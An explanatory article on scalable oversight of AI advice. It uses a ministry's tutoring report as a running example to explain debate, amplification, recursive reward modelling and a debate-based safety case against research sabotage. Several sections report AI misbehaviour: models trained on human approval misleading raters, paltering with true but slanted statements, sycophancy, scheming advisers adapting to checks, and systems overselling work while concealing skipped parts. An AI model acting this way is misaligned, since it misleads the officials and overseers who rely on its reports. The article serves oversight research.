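# Scalable oversight of AI advice on policy and scientific research

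## What AI advice is, and why it is hard to check

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people reliably assess or train AI systems whose work they could not assess unaided. People need such methods when they must decide whether to accept the work of a system that knows more than they do. Governments now ask AI systems for policy analysis and scientists ask them for research results, so AI companies are no longer the only ones with this problem. Here, the *adviser* is the AI system that produces an analysis, a recommendation or a research result, and the *judge* is the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether to accept it.

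Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use medicine to illustrate the problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. A language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of dated and debunked research and amateur writing. Suppose a group of people with no medical training must get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or textbook. They can ask each question in several ways and keep the answers that stay consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong, and they would have no way to tell. The definition in *Scalable Oversight*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, also includes using these methods to give developers a training signal that an AI system cannot easily game.

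Suppose a ministry of education asks an AI adviser whether to fund a national tutoring programme for pupils who have fallen behind. A day later, the ministry receives a forty-page report with a recommendation on the first page. The official who must judge the report and sign it off knows the school system and can check the arithmetic, but she has no time to read the hundred studies in the bibliography and could not rerun the statistical analyses.

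### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train an AI adviser on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the adviser so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This suits goals that are hard to write down but easy to recognise, such as politeness. However, it rewards correctness only as far as the raters can recognise it. A wrong answer that looks right to them scores as well as a right one, and better than a right one that looks doubtful.

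Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained models on two tasks with known right answers, questions about a long passage and programming problems, and paid people to judge the output. Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the passage questions, with one of the two reward models tested, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The models had only 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and a ministry would give its official more than three minutes. But her question has no answer key, and more time helps only if the report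 contains something that would reveal a mistake.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a rater can spot an error depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down the exact rule for deciding.

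The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which people's judgement is "systematically flawed". A ministry could reduce random errors by averaging the judgements of five officials, but if all five lean the same way, their agreement only adds confidence to a wrong answer. In policy, one such task is deciding whether a tutoring scheme that worked in a dozen schools would work in ten thousand. In science, it might be deciding what a set of results implies about the theory behind them. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

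*Benchmarking Real Work*, a series of posts on testing AI capability, points out that a task can be fuzzy because nobody has settled the goal or because nobody can easily check whether the work met it. Tutoring has both problems. The ministry may want higher test scores or a smaller gap between rich and poor pupils, and it can't readily verify a forecast of either. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is and can score many solutions quickly, with little noise. If he is right, the adviser's arithmetic will probably be better than its judgement, and an official who spot-checks the arithmetic will trust the rest of the advice too much.

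"Hard to check" also covers several different things. Cleo Nardo's *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on the post would separate tasks that just take a lot of time or money to verify from the rest. The ministry could pay people to reread all hundred studies on tutoring, but it can't find out just by spending more whether their results will carry over to the whole country.

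### Seven places where advice can lean

Suppose the adviser never writes a false sentence, and researchers have run twenty trials of tutoring. In twelve small trials, experienced teachers taught pupils in pairs, and the pupils gained a lot. In eight large ones, schools hired whoever they could find, and the pupils gained very little. The poorest pupils tended to gain most. The national programme would reach a million pupils at £400 million a year, and the country is short of tutors. The adviser could write either of two reports from these facts.

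| Where it leans | Report in favour | Report against |
|---|---|---|
| The question chosen | Can tutoring help pupils who have fallen behind? | Is tutoring the cheapest way to raise average scores? |
| The evidence selected | The twelve small trials | The eight large trials |
| What it leaves out | The shortage of tutors | The larger gains of the poorest pupils |
| The method of analysis | Counts pupils who attended most sessions: four months of extra progress | Counts every pupil who had the offer of a place: one month |
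| The framing | "About £2 per pupil per school day" | "£400 million every year" |
| The order | Gains on page 1, costs on page 30 | Costs on page 1, gains on page 30 |
| The confidence stated in the summary | "Trials show that tutoring can work" | "Trials have not shown that tutoring works at scale" |

An official who checks every line of either report against its source will find no errors. Every adviser has to choose which question to answer, how to count the pupils and what to put on page one. So a slant in the report proves nothing about the adviser's motive, and the official has no neutral version to compare it with.

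The choice of question may be the hardest to notice, because the official assumes the report answers the question she asked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* worries that people often don't understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right question, let alone to evaluate the design they get back. Omissions are nearly as hard to notice. A well-read official may remember the large trials if the adviser cites only the small ones, but if the report never mentions tutor supply, nothing in it will make her suspicious.

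Paltering is misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling an investor that a fund has historically shown strong returns while leaving out its high risks. In the study's simulated shop, small, older models advised buyers on products. After the researchers trained the models for user satisfaction, an instance of paltering reduced the value a buyer received by 0.89 on the study's scale, up from 0.49 before. That made it more harmful than claims with no evidence behind them, at 0.53. The study's counts of misleading answers need some caution, because people barely agreed on which answers were misleading in these ways, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This suggests that an official would also struggle to spot paltering by eye.

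### Three causes that look alike

Suppose the ministry receives a report in favour of tutoring. The adviser may have recommended it to serve an aim of its own, for instance because the programme would run on its developer's software. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI system scheming if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". Or the adviser may have learned to tell people what they want to hear, and the minister has already promised tutoring in a speech. It may also have made an honest mistake by giving too much weight to small trials, as many human analysts do.

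The official sees the same forty pages in all three cases, but she would want to respond differently to each. Better data and a second look can fix an honest error. If the adviser aims to please, the ministry can keep the minister's opinion out of the request, and the developer can change what it rewards in training. An adviser with a hidden aim is much harder to deal with, because it may adapt to any check it knows about.

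There is evidence that these causes differ inside the model. Liang and colleagues compared a model's claims with the probabilities it assigned to them internally, which they estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions. A model making an honest mistake claims what it "believes". After training for user satisfaction, one model told buyers that a product had the feature they wanted in 84.5% of the cases where it had no information either way, up from 20.9%. Its beliefs had not become much less accurate, but it had mostly stopped reporting them. A ministry will seldom have access to those internal probabilities, and detectors that work for one cause don't work well for another. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had almost perfectly caught a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, which is a rough stand-in for a hidden aim. The method did no better than chance on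 their own models, which had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

The tendency to agree with the user goes by the name of sycophancy, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. Take a user with a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before the training. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the weight of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward score and β is the strength of the training. Write m₁ for the average multiplier among agreeing answers, m₀ for the average among the others, and Z for the average over all of them. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

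p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If half of the answers agreed with the belief to begin with and m₁ is three times m₀, the share rises to 75%. If only 2% agreed to begin with, the same ratio raises the share to about 6%.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their computational experiments. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker pattern in human choices from three large datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters in one dataset favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in another slightly favoured the less agreeable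 one, so a lot depends on who does the rating. The biggest effect they measured in use came from personal context. Placing a profile of the user right before the question raised wrongful agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An official who pastes the minister's speech into her request is doing something similar.

Some behaviour is hard to classify as either pleasing or error. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversell their work on hard-to-check tasks and play down the problems. Sometimes a system lists a limitation in wording that hides that it skipped part of the job, which is an example of the last row of the table. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work in training, and doesn't think the behaviour is sabotage. When he asked a system directly whether it had completed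 its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two Claude models that he was pushing to their limits. He gave about a 70% chance that the exact behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

### Why results often come too late to help

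A judge who can't follow an adviser's reasoning can sometimes rely on its track record. For example, someone who knows no meteorology can still check whether a forecast of rain was right. Bowkis and colleagues think that repeated testing corrects undetected errors in most fields, very well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They worry about AI safety research, where a mistake could cause harm before anyone caught it. School policy is presumably closer to psychology than to physics in how hard its hypotheses are to verify.

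If the ministry funds tutoring, the pupils will sit their exams some years later. By then the minister will probably have moved on and the developer will probably have replaced the adviser. The curriculum and family incomes may also have changed, so nobody can say how much of any change in scores came from tutoring. The ministry will also see only the results of the option it chooses, so it can't compare what the same £400 million would have achieved through tutoring and through smaller classes.

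It could partly fix this by starting the programme in randomly chosen districts and comparing them with the rest. That would be well worth doing, but it would still test the programme more than the advice, because one good outcome is weak evidence about an adviser that may have been lucky. A developer who trains an adviser this year also can't use exam results from years ahead, and has to use the approval of people like the official instead.

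Researchers have proposed giving the judge AI help. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for her to judge. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI systems to help people evaluate the next, harder task. The evidence on such help, and on the need for it, consists of arguments, mathematical proofs, experiments and observed cases from government and research. Most of the experiments depend on the researchers already knowing the right answer, which the official with the tutoring report does not know.

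## How debate and recursive evaluation are meant to work

The forty-page tutoring report is similar to an example from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), which described a big AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all give the judge of such a report AI help, but they differ in who decides what to check. In debate, the adviser's opponent decides, while in amplification the judge decides by choosing the sub-questions. In recursive reward modelling, the judge assigns parts of the checking to AI helpers.

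### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question. Here it is whether the ministry should fund national tutoring.
2. Each states its answer. Adviser A says yes and adviser B says no, though they are free to agree.
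3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The official reads the debate and picks a winner. Her instructions might be to pick the one that said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and the developer trains both to win as often as they can.

Suppose A opens with the twelve trials in which pupils gained a lot. B replies that those trials were small and used experienced teachers, and that pupils gained very little in the eight large ones. A says that the organisers of the large trials hired whoever they could find, while the ministry would insist on qualified teachers. B answers that, at fifty pupils per tutor, a million pupils would need 20,000 qualified tutors, and that the national register shows only 6,000 looking for work. The official couldn't have weighed twenty trials against each other, but she can check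 the register, and B wins if the number is 6,000.

B never mentioned the cost, or many other points it could have raised, because a debate is designed to cover only a few of the possible arguments. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a branching tree, far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and each debater steers towards the branch where the other is weakest. If A had a better reply earlier, a strong A would have used it. One path between two strong debaters is therefore evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

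This is also why a debater that switches arguments loses. In the paper's example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, it should have lost, because it had no argument against Bali. The judge also shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure, since she may have felt sure of Bali before she heard about the passport. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change her mind.

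Debate narrows a disagreement most exactly when the claim is a sum. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but the same method works for a budget. Suppose A claims that tutoring in 10,000 schools would cost £400 million, and B says this is wrong. A must give a separate total for each half of the schools, and loses at once if the two totals don't add up to £400 million. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and B points to it. They keep halving, and after at most 14 rounds they disagree about a single school, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. The official only has to add some numbers and check one school's costs.

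Most policy arguments require weighing several different considerations. Whether tutoring is worth the money, for example, depends on test results, staffing and what else the ministry could buy. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they aren't sure it works for more complicated combinations. If an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters could state their confidence in each piece. An opponent could then attack a weak piece only if that confidence was overstated. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists the choice between two immigration policies as a possible question for debate, along with solving a system of equations. Anyone can tell who won a debate about the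 equations, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but nothing guarantees this for immigration or tutoring.

### Why a liar should lose

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The intuition is that a liar has to make the lie fit with everything else the judge could check. Irving and colleagues tried this with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the two debaters could see, and each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. A liar who claims the picture shows a dog has to explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass, and the honest debater can then point out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in informal games, but they ran no formal test. They say that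 whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate works only if the debaters compete. With a zero-sum reward, B gains nothing by hiding A's lies. If the developer instead tried to reward both for honesty, the two systems could collude by telling lies that agree with each other, because the developer has no way to recognise honesty.

Under the rules, the official must also judge in an unusual way. In a school debating contest, a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered loses points. Here B needs to refute only one of A's arguments, even if A made five, because otherwise A could win by making more arguments than B has time to answer. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this unnatural. For example, if A tells a moving story about a pupil who learned to read and also cites a misleading figure, the official may still side with A because of the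 story, even after B exposes the figure.

The official also has to reward a debater for saying that nobody knows, provided it can defend this. B might argue that the available evidence isn't enough to predict the effect of tutoring on a million pupils, and A could win by showing that it is. If the official accepts such arguments too easily, both debaters will learn to make them about everything and the method will become useless, though she would at least be able to see this happening. If she accepts them too rarely, the debaters will learn to sound sure, and she may never notice.

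If A opens with a falsehood that the official already believes, B may struggle to change her mind. B's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but she doesn't, and people tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among judges, but a vote won't help if the whole department leans towards tutoring after the minister's speech.

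A subtler risk is that training cycles between honesty and lying. If both debaters learn to be honest, they may get worse at catching lies because they no longer encounter any, and one of them can then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules out such cycles, though AI systems that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves had trained stably enough to become very strong.

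These debates are mainly a way of training the adviser, so a ministry might never see them. Once training is over, the developer can stop after step 2 and let the adviser give its answer. Officials wouldn't have to judge most of the training debates either, because the developer can train a second model to predict their verdicts. They would then be trusting an answer because of how the adviser learned to produce it. Officials could still ask for a debate about a particular report, but this would be a separate use from training.

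### Cross-examination

A debate follows only one branch, and a dishonest debater can take advantage of this by using a word in two senses. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the risk of someone defining the same term differently in different sub-claims. Suppose A claims that the programme would move a million pupils forward by four months. This rests on two sub-claims:

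- A million pupils would receive tutoring.
- Pupils who receive tutoring gain four months.

If B challenges the million, A explains that "receive" means being offered a place, which makes that sub-claim true. If B challenges the four months, A explains that "receive" means attending most sessions, which makes that sub-claim true too. B can pursue only one sub-claim, so A can defend whichever one B picks. Yet the combined claim is false, because the average gain among all pupils offered a place was one month.

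Cross-examination fixes this by letting B question a copy of A from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which sub-claim B is about to attack, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. B asks what "receive" means and quotes the reply to the official. B then challenges the four-month figure if the copy says "offered a place", or the one-million figure if it says "attended most sessions". If A later gives a different meaning, the official can see the contradiction without knowing anything about education research. The method needs debaters that a developer can rewind, so it suits AI systems much better than people. It doesn't help when the official's own question contains a vague word.

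### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks such as making economic policy and advancing science, which a single person can neither perform well nor judge well. The person may still be able to break such a task into easier questions. The method repeats four steps:

1. The official takes a hard question and chooses some sub-questions.
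2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The official combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give that combined answer directly.

The model begins by answering at random, so at first the official does all the work and the model learns her answers to easy questions. She can then use the model's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. The official working with copies of the model always does slightly better than the model alone, and the model is repeatedly trained to match that better performance. If she asks five sub-questions each time and the model imitates perfectly, each round adds her own effort to that of five copies. The work behind a single answer therefore equals that of one official in the first round, and of 6, 31, 156 and 781 officials in the next four. To save her time, the developer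 also trains a model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, where new data on long-term results would take ten years to arrive. They split the comparison into the designs' usefulness, costs and risks, and then split each of these further. For tutoring, the official might ask how much pupils gained in the large trials, how many qualified tutors are available, and what smaller classes would achieve for the same £400 million. The official can then split the question about tutors into how many people are on the register and how many of them would take the job at the pay on offer. The breakdown can be inefficient, as long as the combined answer is a bit better than what one copy of the model would have said.

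Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts. The official has to decide how much a smaller gap between rich and poor pupils matters compared with higher average scores. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so the way she splits questions and combines answers defines one. The model learns her priorities and any blind spots she has, along with her methods.

The evidence in the paper comes from five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. A hand-written program split up the problems, and the researchers say their experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a combined answer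 needs several sub-answers to be right. If a recommendation needed 25 sub-answers, each independently right 98% of the time, all of them would be right only about 60% of the time.

The trained model may also reach its answers differently from the official, because it is trained to reproduce her conclusions without the sub-questions that led to them. So if she later asks it why it recommends tutoring, those sub-questions may not be the true explanation.

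Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In both methods, the person deals with small pieces of a big question. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question, while in debate the answer comes from a debater that is rewarded for winning. The bigger difference for the ministry is who has to think of the questions. If the official never thinks to ask about the supply of tutors, amplification in its basic form won't raise it. In a debate, B has a reason to raise it, because doing so could win the debate. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if the developer trained a second model to come up with awkward sub-questions.

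### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed helping the official to score an AI system's answer, whereas amplification helps her to work out her own. In recursive reward modelling, the developer first trains a system on human approval, using tasks that people can judge unaided. That system then helps people to judge a second system on a harder task, the second helps them to judge a third, and so on.

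For the tutoring report, the tree could look like this:

- **Bottom level:** One helper checks each statistic in the report against the original study. Another recalculates the costings, and a third searches for trials that the report doesn't cite. The official can judge this work by checking samples of it.
- **Middle level:** A reviewer assesses the whole review of the evidence. The official couldn't judge that alone, but she can with the bottom helpers' findings in front of her.
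- **Top level:** The adviser writes the full report, and the official scores it with the reviewer's help.

Leike and colleagues give a similar example from science. A developer wants to train an AI system to run experiments and write a paper about them, and trains a second system to check that the experiments were done properly and that the paper reflects the results. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and much of the disagreement about these methods is over whether that is true.

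They also say the list of things to check must be complete. If nobody checks some aspect of the work, the new system might change that aspect in whatever way raises its score. A tree with a helper for statistics and a helper for costings, but none for staffing, would train an adviser without rewarding it for getting staffing right. They suggest having one AI system propose the list and another criticise it for what it leaves out. This reduces the burden on the official, but the list's completeness then depends on whether the critic notices every omission.

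Errors may pass upward too. Suppose the people who trained the statistics helper didn't know the difference between counting every pupil who was offered a place and counting only those who attended. The helper approves the figure of four months because it matches a table in the original study. The reviewer relies on the helper and reports no problems, the official relies on the reviewer, and the adviser learns that this way of counting earns a better score. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow from level to level or whether one could design the training to shrink them, for example by having several helpers check each other. If the errors stayed within bounds, the argument for trusting the top level would resemble a proof by induction, in which trust in each level justifies trust in the next.

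In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that it quickly gets hard to know when to trust the helper. A capable system may be better than its trainers at identifying which tasks they can check, and it could then behave well only on those. Asked which level human institutions reach, he guessed that it was a mixture and that people do worse at higher levels. His example was economic policy, where he wasn't sure that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good.

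### Critiques and the checking of steps

The simplest kind of help is an AI critic that points out flaws. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once someone shows her the faulty line. Leike described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model, though the effect was modest. The ministry could test a critic as he recommends, by planting errors in some reports, giving half of the readers the critic's help and counting how many errors each half finds. The hard part would be making the planted errors resemble the ones that advisers really make.

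Critics make mistakes too. If the critic objects that the report ignored the eight large trials, the adviser could reply that it left them out because they had no control group, and the official again can't tell who is right. A second critic then checks the reply and reports that six of the eight did have one, which the official can confirm by looking at the relevant page of each paper. Irving and colleagues describe this as a ladder in which answers have flaws, claims about flaws have flaws of their own, and debate extends the ladder as far as needed. A single critic takes fewer resources than a full debate. But if a developer rewards it for every objection that the official accepts, it may learn to raise unimportant objections that are easy to accept.

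These methods all judge the finished work. A developer can also reward the individual steps that led to it, which is called process supervision. This helps when the final report hides something about how the adviser produced it. Suppose the adviser tried six ways of counting pupils and reported only the one with the biggest gain. Every number in the report is right, so a critic who reads only the report has nothing to object to. A person who scores each step would see the other five counts and could ask why the report left them out. Scoring each step would also expose the skipped work that Greenblatt complained of.

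Process supervision needs a record that the adviser can't edit. If the adviser writes its own account, it may omit whatever it left out of the report. The record also has to be short enough for the official to judge. An AI system may take thousands of steps in twelve hours of work, so the official would again need helpers or a debate.

### Debate in an AI company's research department

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked out in detail how an AI company might use debate on its own AI adviser. They present this as a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Many of the details are hypothetical and depend on research that nobody has done yet.

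In the sketch, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI system for AI research and worries that the system could sabotage the research, for example with false results. One copy answers the developers' questions and can't run code. Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks, and returns a document much like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

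The researchers train the system with a version of debate in which one side, the prover, breaks its answer into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. They hope this will defeat obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false argument into so many hard steps that the opponent can't find the flaw. Training continues while the system is in use. Debate is also used for process supervision, which means that each action the system takes is examined, for example by considering whether it is the right next step for answering the research question. A separately trained checker then debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps less than it seems to, because a claim that reliably fools the judge will pass every debate.

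The safety case makes four main claims:

1. **The system has learned to play the debate game well.** Neither side could do much better by changing how it plays. This needs a proof that such players can exist without impossible amounts of computing, and signs that training has levelled off. It also needs evidence that the system hasn't avoided some good strategies so that training wouldn't reinforce them. The researchers don't know how to get that evidence, and they call this a major gap.
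2. **Playing well means giving mostly correct answers.** Nobody can check the answers directly, so the argument compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would explore every branch of the argument and consult a judge on each. It needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same results as that procedure, and reasons to think that the procedure finds the truth. It also assumes that human judges don't err systematically, or only a little, which the researchers expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish.
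3. **The error rate stays low in use.** This rests on the continued training, which has to happen often enough to correct any drift.
4. **A few errors can't do serious harm.** This rests on an estimate of how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, the company should expect about ten bad actions. If sabotage would need fifty, the company is probably safe, as long as the system can't save up its errors from one run to the next.

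The ministry couldn't use this argument as it stands, because the sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, such as whether to fund tutoring. The fourth claim is an even bigger problem. One choice about how to count pupils could decide where £400 million goes, so a single bad action may be enough to cause serious harm. The researchers say the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great damage.

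The sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers, so it would not count the seven kinds of slant in the tutoring report as dishonest, because none of them involves an incorrect answer. Buhl and colleagues admit in a footnote that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or a poor choice of framing. They think debating each action helps a bit, but that other methods may be needed to catch choices that are harmless individually but harmful together. The ministry could at least have the advisers debate a better question, such as whether someone who read only this report would make the same decision as someone who read all twenty trials.

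They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for drifting away from the engineering practice it borrows from. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it restricts the setting from the start and includes continued training while the system is in use.

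### What the judge has to do

The table compares how each method handles the seven places where the tutoring report could be slanted. The entries are based on the procedures, so they describe what each method can examine when everyone involved does their part well.

| Method | What the judge has to do | Places it examines | Places it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide who is right on the last disputed point | Evidence, omissions, method and confidence, if the opponent raises them | The question, since both sides answer the one they were given; framing and order, unless she penalises misleading statements |
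| Cross-examination | Notice when two answers conflict | Method and confidence, where a word or number changes its meaning | Omissions, order |
| Amplification | Choose the sub-questions and combine the answers | The question, framing and order, which are now largely her own choices; evidence and method, where she asks about them | Omissions that she doesn't think of either |
| Recursive reward modelling | Score the report using the helpers' findings | Any place that has a helper | Any place that has none, and errors that the helpers share |
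| Critique, and critique of critiques | Confirm or reject each flaw | Evidence, omissions, method and confidence | Order and framing, where it is hard to show that anything is wrong |
| Process supervision | Judge each step of the work | The adviser's reading of the question, evidence and method | Framing and order, unless she also judges the steps of the writing |

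## Arguments about whether advice is easier to check than to produce

Debate and the related methods help the official only if she can check the pieces of the tutoring report more easily than she could have produced them. Researchers disagree about how often that is true. They have mostly argued about it in the context of AI safety, especially alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

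### The case that checking is easier

Leike thinks that evaluating something is easier than generating it in many fields. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. A school timetable can take weeks to build, for example, but anyone can check the finished one for clashes. Sports fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose between phones they couldn't build. Leike accepts exceptions such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he claims the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

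Leike considers what would happen if judging a research idea were as hard as coming up with it. A researcher with a good idea couldn't convince anyone else of it, and the field would have to wait for everyone to have the same idea separately. Leike thinks this would be strange, and that makes him hopeful.

Leike's argument works best when ideas come from colleagues who are mostly trying to be right. People may recognise a good idea from such a colleague and still fail to reject a bad one from a system trained to be convincing. Leike raises this objection himself and proposes starting with research whose flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out, though he says it is hard to know which research that is.

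The tutoring report contains claims of both types. If it overlooks a trial, a critic can hand the official the missing paper. But suppose it also claims that no other use of £400 million would help pupils more. One better use would refute this, while the official could confirm it only by looking at every alternative. Critics may therefore help her reject bad advice much more than they help her gain confidence in good advice.

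Optimists can also take some encouragement from the history of science, because scientists have repeatedly arrived at truths that nobody knew beforehand. They ran experiments, reviewed each other's papers and shared what they found, and many worked for years on problems they cared about. Markets helped too, by rewarding promising ideas before anyone knew whether they would work. Developers could imitate each of these methods, for instance by rewarding an AI system for correct predictions or for ideas that change a good forecaster's mind.

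Some scientific practices would be easier to imitate than others. Peer review didn't stop researchers in several fields from trying one analysis after another until they got a publishable result, and an AI adviser trained on reviewers' approval could learn to do the same. Sharing results honestly depends on good faith, which is hard to train for. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that people live under don't constrain AI systems.

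### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they can use experiments or mathematics. They still need judgement to interpret the results, but they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates, they can only think and argue, and he considers their record of judging such work much weaker.

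Carlsmith's distinction between conceptual research and normal science depends on whether a test is available when people need it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't class it as conceptual research because people could test it with mathematics and observations. A forecast has a right answer, but people learn it too late to use it. By this standard, a tutoring trial is normal science, while predicting the effects of a national programme is closer to conceptual research. Carlsmith also notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist.

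His plan has three stages:

1. Automate the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check.
2. Use a great deal of this research to test ways of evaluating AI work, including debate, studies of how AI behaviour carries over to new tasks, and tools for looking inside models.
3. Use the methods that pass these tests to help automate conceptual research.

Carlsmith suggests experiments for the second stage. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also build a simulated society and use it to check predictions about policies. Researchers could use a simulated school system to test a method of judging advice,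 but it would be poor evidence about tutoring itself, because the simulated pupils would learn at whatever rate the designers chose.

Carlsmith wants AI systems that do research as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest target than an adviser that is always right. Such systems would allow much more research to be done. But people already disagree about which alignment research is good, so they would also disagree about whether a system had reached that level.

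People also judge work partly by its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because this suspect probably couldn't make up such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. Similarly, a well-argued report gives the official less reason to accept its conclusion if the adviser could argue equally well for the opposite one. The official may also have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the answer right.

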